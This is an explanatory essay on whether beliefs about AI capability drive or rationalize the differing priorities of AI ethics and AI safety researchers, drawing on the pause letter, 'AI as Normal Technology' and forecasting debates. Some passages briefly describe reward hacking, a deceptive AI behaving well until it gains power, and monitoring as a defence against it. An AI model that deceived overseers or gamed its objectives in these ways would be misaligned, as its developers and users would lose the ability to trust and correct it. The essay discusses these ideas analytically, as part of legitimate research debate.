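# Whether beliefs about AI capability drive or rationalize the priorities of AI ethics and AI safety

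## The two camps and the question of which belief comes first

AI ethics and AI safety are fields of research and advocacy concerned with the harm that artificial intelligence does or could do. The ethics camp prioritises harm that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, exploited labour, surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies. The safety camp prioritises catastrophic harm from more capable systems, including the loss of human control over them. Safety researchers also mostly expect faster progress in AI than ethics researchers do. How these expectations are connected to the camps' priorities isn't obvious. Someone may fear catastrophe because they expect very capable AI soon, but people may also start with moral and political commitments and then settle on the forecasts that suit them.

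Plenty of people belong to both camps, or to neither. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe the two-camp picture as a caricature, worth studying because it influences public debate. The camps overlap and disagree internally, and the picture leaves out regulators, open-source developers and AI security professionals, among others. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, but that 51% of authors with at least two papers had work that touched both fields. The 51% figure is probably too high, because papers were sorted by keyword and one ethics term in one safety paper is enough to classify its author as "mixed".

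### What each camp works on, and where

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who works mostly on AI safety, says the two fields differ largely in emphasis. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) lists bias, deepfakes, intellectual property, privacy and energy use as typical subjects of AI ethics, and describes safety work as concentrating on what happens once AI becomes capable enough to rival humanity for control.

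The two fields also have different origins. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who analysed superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, and to later engineers who turned that worry into technical problems. One such problem is reward hacking, where a system scores well on its objective in a way its designers never wanted. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, strongly influenced AI safety. AI ethics drew on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. To explain the same failure, a safety researcher will often look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher will look for an old injustice that the system has copied and spread.

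AI ethics has its own conferences, chiefly FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had to supplement the safety half of their 3,555-paper comparison with preprints from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. Peer-reviewed safety papers mostly appear at the big technical conferences. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, overtaking the number of ethics papers (1,213). Machine-learning and language-processing venues accounted for 97.1% of the safety papers.

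Of those safety papers, 72% were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 papers out of 2,182 dealt mainly with controlling untrustworthy systems, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk. Silva and Oduro see this as a gap between what the field argues in public and what it researches. That's partly fair, but the count leaves out preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears, and someone may study interpretability because they fear losing control. Still, the result shows why a person's priority, meaning their judgement about which harm deserves attention, money or law first, can look different in what they say and in what they work on.

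### The pause letter and the reply

The split became widely visible in March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. It eventually gathered 31,810 signatures.

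The letter's argument starts from capability. Its first sentence concerns the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence", and it later claims, citing two papers on GPT-4, that existing systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. It then turns to propaganda, lost jobs, and nonhuman minds that might replace humanity. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, is the first item in its list of supporting research.

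"They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper," Gebru wrote of the letter, as the Mail & Guardian reported. On 31 March the four published a joint reply through DAIR, a research institute for AI ethics. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harm to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the statement at greater length, including its three present dangers: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands. The four supported some of the letter's proposals but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They also objected to longtermism, the moral view that gives great weight to people who may live in the far future, and blamed the race to build larger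 systems on the profit motive.

So the reply contains disagreements about capability, morality and corporate power. Neither the reply nor the letter shows which beliefs came first. Mitchell did make a charge about order, though. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she objected that by treating questionable ideas as given, the letter "asserts a set of priorities" that benefits the institute's supporters. Other critics focused on which harms the letter would reduce. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whose argument Fortune (2023) summarised, complained that it offered nothing against careless misinformation, unpaid use of artists' work or leaks of personal data.

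Signing the letter was a poor guide to what a person believed. Struckman and Kupiec, in *Communications of the ACM*, questioned 37 signatories and found that many neither expected nor advocated a pause, and that many weren't mainly worried about existential risk. They signed because they thought companies were releasing poorly understood systems too fast. Their worries included misinformation, job losses, the influence of a few large companies and the working conditions of people who label data, which is close to the list in the reply. Thirty-seven people can't represent more than thirty thousand signatories, but their answers show that a person could sign without holding the safety camp's forecast.

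Bender rejected the word "schism" for the divide between the two groups. In a July 2023 post excerpted by OODA Loop, she argued that the word implies something that was once whole, and the two groups never were. The Future of Life Institute has continued to campaign on both current and future harms. It joined a youth organisation in October 2023 to propose policies that address them together, and in September 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be built safely. Staff of several AI companies made a softer version of the demand to slow down in a July 2026 statement, which asked Washington to support tools for "pacing" development but didn't ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026).

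### From a capability belief to a priority

A capability belief is a belief about what AI systems can do now or will be able to do by some date. Usually, people who expect rapid progress fear catastrophe, and people who doubt it emphasize present harm. The doubt and the concern about present harm often appear in the same work. In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) dispute the assumption that larger systems are more valuable and examine the harm caused by the race for scale. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) denies that the term refers to any coherent set of existing or near-future technologies. A month later, in the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), she urged scholars to speak up about environmental damage and exploitative labour.

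The pairing has exceptions. Häggström describes a third group, the accelerationists (among them the investor Marc Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen), who expect great benefits from AI and fear above all that regulation will delay them. High expectations of AI are therefore not enough to make a person fear it. Some work also fits both camps. *Position: AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025), for example, argues that safety researchers should address the displacement of workers, unequal access to AI and royalties for creative labour.

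Exceptions like these are possible because several premises stand between a capability belief and a priority:

1. What AI can do, and by when. Häggström separates the claim that machines vastly better than humans at the relevant tasks are possible from the claim that they could arrive fairly soon.
2. How fast it spreads. A mediocre hiring program can do a great deal of harm if thousands of employers use it.
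3. Whether people can control it. The safety argument needs the further premise that a very capable system may pursue goals its makers didn't intend.
4. How bad the harm would be, from a lost job or a wrongful arrest up to human extinction.
5. Whether work on it now helps.
6. Whose losses count, and for how much. Bristow and colleagues associate the safety camp with protecting the greatest number, future generations included, and the ethics camp with protecting those who already bear the heaviest burdens.

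People rarely spell out every step of their reasoning. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences in opinion about AI risk, reconstructs one argument that two speakers made: if the danger is centuries away, action today is unlikely to affect it and later generations will be better placed to act, so present harms should take priority. The conclusion depends partly on the forecast and partly on the premise that early action is unlikely to help. A person could accept the distant date and still reject the conclusion, for instance because they think safety research takes a very long time.

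Estimating the overall risk from AI means multiplying the probabilities of several premises, so people who agree on one premise can still reach very different estimates. Suppose two people both see an even chance that AI will outperform humans at most intellectual work by 2035. One thinks such systems would have a one in five chance of escaping human control, and the other thinks the chance is one in a thousand. Their estimates of the overall risk are then 10% and 0.05%, a 200-fold difference despite identical beliefs about capability.

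A harm can be grave without being the top priority, and the dispute over which harms to prioritize is sharpest if attention to one reduces attention to the other. Häggström points out that alarm about catastrophe could instead draw people into the whole subject. He cites two preliminary studies. In one, attention and resources for AI ethics seemed to grow during 2023, after the letters on catastrophic risk. In the other, an experiment, reading about AI safety first made people more supportive of work on ethics problems. He considers neither conclusive, but they are some evidence against critics who confidently treat safety work as a distraction.

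It is uncertain which premise divides the camps most. In *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an early version of their paper, Bristow and colleagues called the likelihood of out-of-control AI "arguably the main difference". By 2024 they called it "one of the root differences" and had added values as a separate difference, which they think remains however likely a person considers catastrophe.

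### Three possible orders

Beliefs about AI capability may drive priorities. A person forms a view of what AI can do and reasons from it to a harm to worry about. If that view changes and the other premises stay the same, the priority should change too. An ethics researcher who came to expect uncontrollable systems within ten years would feel drawn to work on them, and a safety researcher who decided that progress had stalled would have reason to look for another problem.

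The forecast and the priority may instead both come from a prior commitment, meaning a moral or political outlook, or a loyalty to a group, that a person had before looking at the evidence on AI. Someone who distrusts technology companies has a motive to doubt that they are building anything of historic power. Someone whose friends and career are tied to preventing extinction has a motive to believe that the companies are building such a technology. The forecast and the priority would then go together without either causing the other.

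The priority may also not depend on the belief. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the pause letter also cited, said in a comment that PC Gamer reprinted that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make risks such as climate change worse. Someone who fights biased hiring software because it hurts applicants today does not need an opinion about what AI will be able to do in 2035. Likewise, someone who thinks even a tiny chance of extinction is intolerable may not care much whether it is five years away or fifty.

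The order may differ from person to person. Certain beliefs about AI capability usually accompany certain priorities, but this would be true whether the belief produced the priority or a commitment produced both, so the pattern isn't evidence for one over the other. If the priorities don't depend on the belief, the pattern needs another explanation, perhaps that people pick up forecasts from the colleagues they happen to work with.

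Commitment could shape a forecast through motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favors the conclusion one wants, such as by reading a welcome study quickly and searching an unwelcome one for flaws. Rationalization is giving a reason for a position that one reached on other grounds. The two often occur together, but one can occur without the other. A safety researcher who joined the field because friends had, but now explains the choice by the pace of AI progress, is rationalizing. So is an ethics researcher who started out of anger at a company but now explains the choice by the errors of language models. The reasons they give may still be true.

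Motivated reasoning can end in sincere belief, but people also state beliefs for effect, without necessarily holding them. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined more than 350 others in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). According to Bristow and colleagues, such talk makes companies' products sound powerful, attracts investors and recruits, and can win the companies influence over regulation. But gaining from a claim doesn't show that a person disbelieves it, and *Measuring the Machine* (2026) treats money and competition as contributing factors that can't explain the divide alone.

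People may also come to believe what they at first only said. Häggström suspects, but admits this is speculation, that some ethics researchers began dismissing catastrophe as science fiction to sound level-headed, and came to believe it after repeating it enough. An executive who talks up the dangers of AI to impress investors could come to believe in them the same way.

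## The view that forecasts of AI progress set the priorities

Perhaps the two camps differ mainly in how capable they expect AI to become. Someone who thinks AI will stay roughly as capable as it is now will study how people use it today and whom it hurts. Someone who expects far more powerful systems soon will worry about those systems. If so, the camps could share most of their values, and each would adopt much of the other's agenda if it accepted the other's forecast.

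Narayanan and Kapoor, who had criticised the pause letter for neglecting present harms, come close to stating this view outright. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists discrimination, job losses, inequality, concentrated power and mass surveillance among the systemic risks of AI. They rank these above catastrophic risks conditionally, writing that "if AI is normal technology, these risks become far more important." They also grant that if future AI is a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people, limiting who can obtain it would be an appealing policy, "possibly even a necessary one".

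People with higher expectations of AI make similar statements. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) says the fundamental question is whether AI is normal. "I can understand a plan to treat AI as a 'normal' technology," he writes, in a passage that Kapoor and Narayanan quote in their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute). Such a plan might let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China. He can also understand a plan to treat AI as abnormal and stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. He concludes that AI is abnormal. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) reduces the debate to whether AI will be able to do everything a person can do. For those who believe it will, it is "almost tautological" that no jobs will be left, and for those who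 don't, the reverse is equally obvious. This conditional has the same form as the one about extinction, but it concerns jobs.

The question has also become a common starting point for policy discussion. Ezra Klein discussed it with Narayanan in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) opens with a chapter on what kind of technology AI is, ahead of the chapter on global risks. None of this proves that anyone's forecast produced their priorities, since people can be wrong about what would change their minds.

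### The reasoning on each side

A safety researcher's argument depends on timing. Within years, companies will build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, including AI research. Nobody has a reliable method for controlling such systems, and finding one could take as long as building them. If a system escaped control, people might get no second attempt, so they should work on control now, before the danger is visible. A biased hiring program does real damage, but later applicants can still get it corrected.

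Setting priorities by forecasts requires acting on harm that nobody has yet observed. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) defend doing so in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They value evidence, but argue that governments that demand too much of it before regulating will systematically neglect certain risks. They cite the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for "evidence-based policy" helped people play down the danger.

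A sceptic about AI progress sees that existing systems make mistakes that are hard to predict. The sceptic therefore expects hospitals, courts and large firms to take a long time to trust AI with important decisions, and considers the powerful autonomous systems of the safety argument a distant prospect. Meanwhile, people are already losing jobs, privacy or fair treatment because of existing AI. These victims can be identified, and the remedies are mostly familiar, such as audits, liability and labour law. The sceptic therefore gives priority to these present harms.

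According to this argument, unreliability makes an AI takeover less likely but a wrongful arrest or an unfair rejection more likely. A low opinion of AI can therefore raise a person's estimate of present harm and lower their estimate of future catastrophe. This would explain why the two attitudes so often occur together, even if nobody chose the forecast for political reasons.

### AI as normal technology

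Narayanan and Kapoor have made the most explicit empirical case for the sceptic's order of priorities, although they don't regard themselves as AI sceptics. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe current AI, to predict how it will develop in the foreseeable future, and to recommend treating it as a tool that people can control.

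*AI as Normal Technology* separates four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals and firms adopt the products, and society slowly reorganises around them. Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate the stages with software: large language models, then an AI code editor, then individuals creating simple apps, and finally extreme personalisation. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden advance in methods needn't cause sudden social change.

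One limit is the gap between what a system can do and how reliably it does it. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and better data, but took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Narayanan gave a smaller example in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. He found AI research tools more useful than shopping agents because a research tool only generates text, while a shopping agent takes real actions that can be costly.

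Standard tests mostly measure capability. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving, more than a lawyer's practical skills. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts that define human-level AI by exam scores have the same problem.

Their discussion of adoption draws on their earlier review of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most of these programs rely on decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool for predicting sepsis, from the company Epic, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Generative AI seemed to spread faster, and 40% of American adults used it in August 2024,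 but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electricity did not show up in productivity figures until nearly 40 years after the first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and their way of working.

These figures are from 2024 or earlier, and the argument depends mostly on the historical comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI resembles past technologies closely enough for the usual patterns to hold, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. Someone who expects AI to do much of the redesigning itself has a reason to reject that assumption, because electric motors couldn't reorganise the factory.

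### Why slow effects change the priorities

The usual fear of losing control is that growing capability will give AI systems more power, and that this power will then escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. Unlike the safety camp, they think people can keep very capable systems from gaining dangerous power in the first place. They argue that organisations hand over important decisions only after a system has done well at lesser ones, so a robot that robbed a shop when its owner asked for paperclips would never be trusted with important decisions.

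A deceptive system might pass such trials by behaving well until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an important engineering problem. They count on monitoring, defences outside the AI system and other AI systems that help detect deception. People in the safety camp would probably find this the weakest part of the argument and reply that a sufficiently capable system could defeat all of these safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI themselves.

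They call catastrophic misalignment, where an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is, as further measurements established whether the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth. No such research is needed to establish that inequality and surveillance are real risks, because they come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends.

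The policy they derive is resilience, or building up society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Much of it would help whichever forecast is right:

- protecting the free press and fair labour markets;
- building technical expertise in government and requiring transparency from developers;
- early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

Other measures depend on the forecast. Releasing models openly and encouraging competition spreads power if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these measures cautiously while preparing to change course. They reject nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models, because it concentrates power and creates single points of failure. A person who expected superintelligence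 would have good reason to oppose open release and competition and to support nonproliferation. The answers to some of the hardest policy questions depend on the forecast, but the camps could cooperate on a fairly long list of other measures without agreeing on it.

A legal reviewer in Jotwell thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's argument leaves room for laws on misinformation, deepfakes, labour displacement and environmental damage. But people who agree about present harms may still disagree with the essay. Watters (2026), a critic of AI in education, objects in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* to calling AI normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't rely only on a forecast. They argue, as a political principle, that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject, and they allow that values may form part of a worldview like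 theirs.

### What they have said as models improved

Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, called the surge strange. They had predicted slow effects even if capabilities advanced rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against their view. They said they would be more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which it automates AI research to build better AI. They thought the field was nowhere close to this at the time, and they doubted it would lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system.

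The guide was partly a response to Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The two sides disagreed even about which forecast mattered. Alexander considered self-improvement a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger dispute, but Narayanan and Kapoor did not.

The guide also said that readers could accept either the argument about the economy or the argument about safety without the other. Thompson, for example, agreed that AI would change the labour market slowly, but worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their reply of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that an attacker doesn't have to wait for a company to reorganise. Slow adoption is therefore a reason to worry less about sudden mass unemployment, but it gives little reassurance about hackers.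 Their case on misuse rests instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. They conceded that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk and that restricting access to advanced systems might help for a while. They still preferred resilience, since freely downloadable models were only months behind the best closed ones.

They have also remained interested in reliability. A paper they co-wrote, which the Berkman Klein Center (2026) described in February, proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind accuracy. In July, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference that the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as self-improvement. He added that the choice of forecast had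 large practical consequences, since people who expect AI to replace them within a few years might rush to build wealth, while those who expect it to amplify their abilities should build skills.

By November 2026, the possibility they had hardly discussed was first on their research agenda. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL, said they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly, and planned regular tests of progress towards self-improvement. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers and its progress on open-ended tasks.

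Their policy has changed much less. They still emphasise resilience and want to reform institutions so that society can adapt. This is consistent with their theory, which never depended on slow progress in capability. The forecast-first view therefore fits them only if "forecast" covers how fast AI spreads and whether people stay in control. If "forecast" means only a belief about what AI will be able to do by a certain date, it doesn't explain much of their disagreement with the safety camp.

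### Extrapolating a trend or waiting for its effects

People can also disagree about how much to conclude from the same trend. In *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), Samuel Hammond sides with those who project trends forward over those who wait for observed effects. He blames "exponential blindness" for repeated underestimates of AI. His main example is that the length of task AI can complete reliably has been doubling every five to seven months, according to measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

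If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every six months, from one hour today, it would reach 16 hours in two years and 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work, in five. An observer who waited for AI to replace a whole project team would miss most of this progress. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued in a preprint that the curve was about to flatten. Hammond recounts that, on the same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the trend. The releases are good evidence against an imminent plateau but weaker evidence against a later one, because a curve that eventually flattens can look exponential for a long time.

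Extrapolation has a mixed record at predicting how AI will affect society. Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author of *AI 2027*, published a forecast in 2021 called *What 2026 looks like*. Narayanan and Kapoor consider its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. Vinsel (2026) argues in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* that people are adopting generative AI in an ordinary, even boring, way. So an extrapolator can be right about capability while an empiricist is right about its effects so far. Which of them gives better advice depends on how harm would arrive. People can observe and respond to harm that grows gradually, but if it comes suddenly after years of apparent calm, the evidence that would convince an empiricist may come too late.

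### What should happen if forecasts come first

If forecasts set priorities, a person's forecast should change before their priority does, and a large surprise about AI should eventually change both. A smaller surprise might change only the forecast. Suppose an ethics researcher puts the chance of uncontrollable AI within ten years at 1% and would change fields at 10%. New evidence that raises the estimate to 4% quadruples it, but the researcher would not change fields. Even after the estimate passes 10%, grants, skills and colleagues can delay the move. The view would lose support if people regularly switched priorities first and adopted the matching forecast afterwards, or if large surprises changed forecasts but left priorities the same for years.

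In November 2026, METR estimated that progress in AI research and development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, mostly because of the company's own use of AI. According to *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026), the report "spooked a lot of rationalists and AI insiders" about how soon self-improvement could arrive. But many of these people were already worried about catastrophe, so their alarm is weak evidence about what sets priorities. A sceptic who changed both their forecast and their work would be better evidence, and the best-known candidate is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who turned towards safety.

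### Forecasts chosen to fit

One objection to this view is that a person can choose the forecast that supports a priority they already have. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks the normal-technology essay is popular "primarily because people would like it to be true, myself included". Critics of fast forecasts raise a similar objection. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) counts an "intelligence explosion" among the promises of the AI boom. He points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the most useful evidence shortly before selling shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

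Both suspicions are reasonable, but wanting a forecast to be true doesn't make it false, and a company with shares to sell may really be speeding up. The best reply from people who hold these views is to make forecasts that could be proved wrong. Hammond's trend could have broken when the Pennsylvania preprint appeared, but it held. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They also told readers not to count GPT-5 as evidence in their favour.

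Their reply would be stronger if more outcomes could count against them. They describe the core thesis as "almost tautological" to many readers, and a claim that fits both disappointing models and breakthroughs is hard to disprove. Self-improvement is the main outcome they have named that would count against it. STABL repeatedly tests whether AI agents can do open-ended research, so if the agents' papers start to pass review, the results should be awkward for them.

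## The view that political and moral commitments select the capability belief

Each camp accuses the other of believing what suits it. People who expect very powerful AI say the critics doubt it because they resent the technology companies. The critics say those people expect it because they long for a turning point in history or have built careers on the prospect of one.

Both accusations claim that a belief about AI capability is wrong or poorly supported, and that people hold it because they want to. Writers on both sides usually document the first claim far better than the second. Showing that a belief is poorly supported doesn't prove a motive, since people also form such beliefs by trusting the wrong experts, relying on old information or never trying the product.

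### The charge against AI's critics

In early 2026 the writer Dan Kagan-Kans argued in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* that the American left had decided to hate, mock and ignore AI all at once. He quoted The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1, which had all described language models as programs that predict words or rearrange old text without understanding it. He traced this description to Bender and the *Stochastic Parrots* paper. N+1 had also predicted in autumn 2025 that AI's improvement would stall. Within weeks, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that he thought could change daily life.

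Kagan-Kans compared the dismissals to climate denial. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which can seem too little to warm a planet if one doesn't know how its molecules absorb infrared radiation. Similarly, a person can know that a language model predicts the next word without knowing how large its effects will be.

He is right about the mechanism, but the comparison also hints at bad faith, for which he offers little evidence. Four quotations show that four magazines printed the same dismissal, but not how often they printed it or what else they printed. The Nation later ran *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), in which Futrelle took the opposite view and told readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Not everyone on the left changed their view. In October 2026 the socialist magazine International Viewpoint introduced a series by Smith, *In the crosshairs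 of AI*, as a discussion of the financial and existential "hype" around AI.

Kagan-Kans's own explanation relies little on motive. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at the University of Cambridge, told him that the researchers most optimistic about rapid progress had disproportionately left for industry, partly because companies have the computing power. The academics who remain are more sceptical, and their published work describes old models because peer review is slow. People on the left tend to listen to academics and distrust companies. Someone could therefore come to think AI is weak without wanting it to be, though their politics would still have influenced the belief by affecting whom they trust.

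Bender has argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot "in principle" learn meaning. Kagan-Kans points out that no improvement in performance could count against this claim, and he considers it more a philosophical definition than an empirical description. If so, the commitment that selected her view of AI was a theory of language she brought from linguistics, and politics may have had little to do with it. Kagan-Kans thinks that people who repeat her phrase third-hand mistake it for a measurement of what AI can do.

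The journalist Kelsey Piper makes a related complaint in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. She borrows the term "highbrow misinformation" from Joseph Heath, who used it for climate claims that are rarely false but mislead well-informed readers. She criticizes an essay in The Atlantic by Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote that language models make statistical guesses about the next word instead of thinking. To show what a pure text predictor does, Piper installed GPT-2, an old model trained only to continue text. When she asked it who was president in 1880, it continued her sentence with invented history. Developers also train modern chatbots to follow instructions and prefer accurate answers.

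One reader objected that Harper was right, because chatbots still predict text piece by piece and further training only shifts the predictions. The reader is correct about the mechanism, so Piper goes too far when she calls Harper's description false. But according to Piper, Harper uses the description to rebut the claim that AI will soon transform employment, and the description doesn't refute that claim, which depends on what the systems can do.

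Piper explains the disagreement mostly by experience. She says socialists tend to think AI is hype, except for those with data-analysis jobs, who have seen it do things they knew were hard. She gives no data, but if she is right, a person's job predicts their opinion of AI better than their politics does.

In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk distinguishes people who call AI incompetent, people who call it a stochastic parrot and people who expect it to have little economic effect. He calls their denial "cope", a story people tell themselves for comfort. He shows that some critics are careless, such as Jia Tolentino, who condemned AI in *The New Yorker* while admitting that she had never used ChatGPT. But he has no evidence that any of them find comfort in denial, and those who expect little economic effect include economists with a serious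 argument about slow adoption.

Mounk is convinced that people underestimate AI, but he also admits that he finds it hard to act on this belief, and most articles in his magazine, Persuasion, don't discuss AI. So even a strong belief about AI's capability didn't determine his priorities.

The historian Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, makes the climate comparison as a progressive criticising his own side. He accuses sceptics of changing their objections, saying first that AI could only mimic, then that it could pass tests but no serious business used it, then that businesses used it but the finances didn't add up. If one person kept a conclusion while replacing each refuted reason with a new one, that would be good evidence of rationalization. But Bregman doesn't name anyone who did this, and different critics may have had different objections. He also grants that some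 were right about machine-generated junk, biased training data and energy use.

His best example is an MIT study that journalists took to show that 95% of companies' AI pilots had failed. The 95% included the 80% of companies that had never run a pilot. Of the 20% that had, about a quarter succeeded within six months. Critics who wanted AI to fail had a reason not to check the figure, but so did reporters who were short of time.

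### Motives for weak arguments

Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, four members of a philosophy and psychology laboratory at Boston University, go furthest in describing a motive. Their 2026 essay is an adversarial collaboration, and their views on AI range from cautious optimism to extreme worry. They argue that language models threaten the income of writers, artists and academics, and also their status, because the knowledge that sets these people apart could become easy for anyone to get. Anger at technology executives who sided with Donald Trump, they say, adds to the hostility. In their account, intellectuals then look for arguments against AI without examining them closely, and other intellectuals supply those arguments in return for attention. People whose jobs are safe may also oppose AI because doing so signals moral seriousness to their friends.

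As evidence, Kumar and colleagues examine three common arguments: that AI is unreliable, that it is ruining the environment and that companies built it on theft. Their most concrete reply is to the environmental argument. They estimate that a year of heavy chatbot use causes about 11 kg of carbon dioxide emissions, while the average American causes 14 tonnes a year, about 1,300 times as much. They add that data centres had existed for decades before people worried about their environmental impact, and that the worry grew only after AI had angered people for other reasons.

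The timing is the essay's closest thing to evidence of motive, but it has an innocent explanation. Kumar and colleagues themselves cite projections that AI's environmental toll will double or triple within five years, so people may have started worrying because of that growth. A better test, which the essay doesn't include, would compare people whose jobs AI threatens with similar people whose jobs are safe. If motives matter as much as Kumar and colleagues think, the threatened group should accept weaker arguments.

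Only the first of the three arguments is about capability. Someone who exaggerates the water use of data centres, for example, can still expect AI to surpass people within five years. The essay therefore plausibly explains why intellectuals dislike AI, but it offers less support for the idea that dislike lowers their estimate of what AI can do. The authors say that many critics have only used models several years out of date, which would produce low estimates whatever the critics' motives. They also say that a motive doesn't refute an argument, and that academics know the institutions AI may be damaging. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compared asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber, though taxi drivers have relevant knowledge as well as an interest in the answer.

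### Useless, and a threat to jobs

Kagan-Kans also accuses the critics of contradicting themselves by saying that managers will replace workers with a machine that can't do the work. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow describes bosses firing productive people and installing "janky" AI. Bender and Alex Hanna, in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, tell readers that AI won't take their job but will make it worse. If critics switch between calling AI worthless and calling it dangerous, depending on which is more damaging, they are probably reasoning backwards from their dislike of AI.

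But the two claims are compatible if employers care about something other than quality. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Doctorow argues that AI companies promise investors that a boss will fire a worker, keep half of the salary and pay the other half to the AI company. The worker is fired once the boss believes the AI salesman, even if the AI can't do the job.

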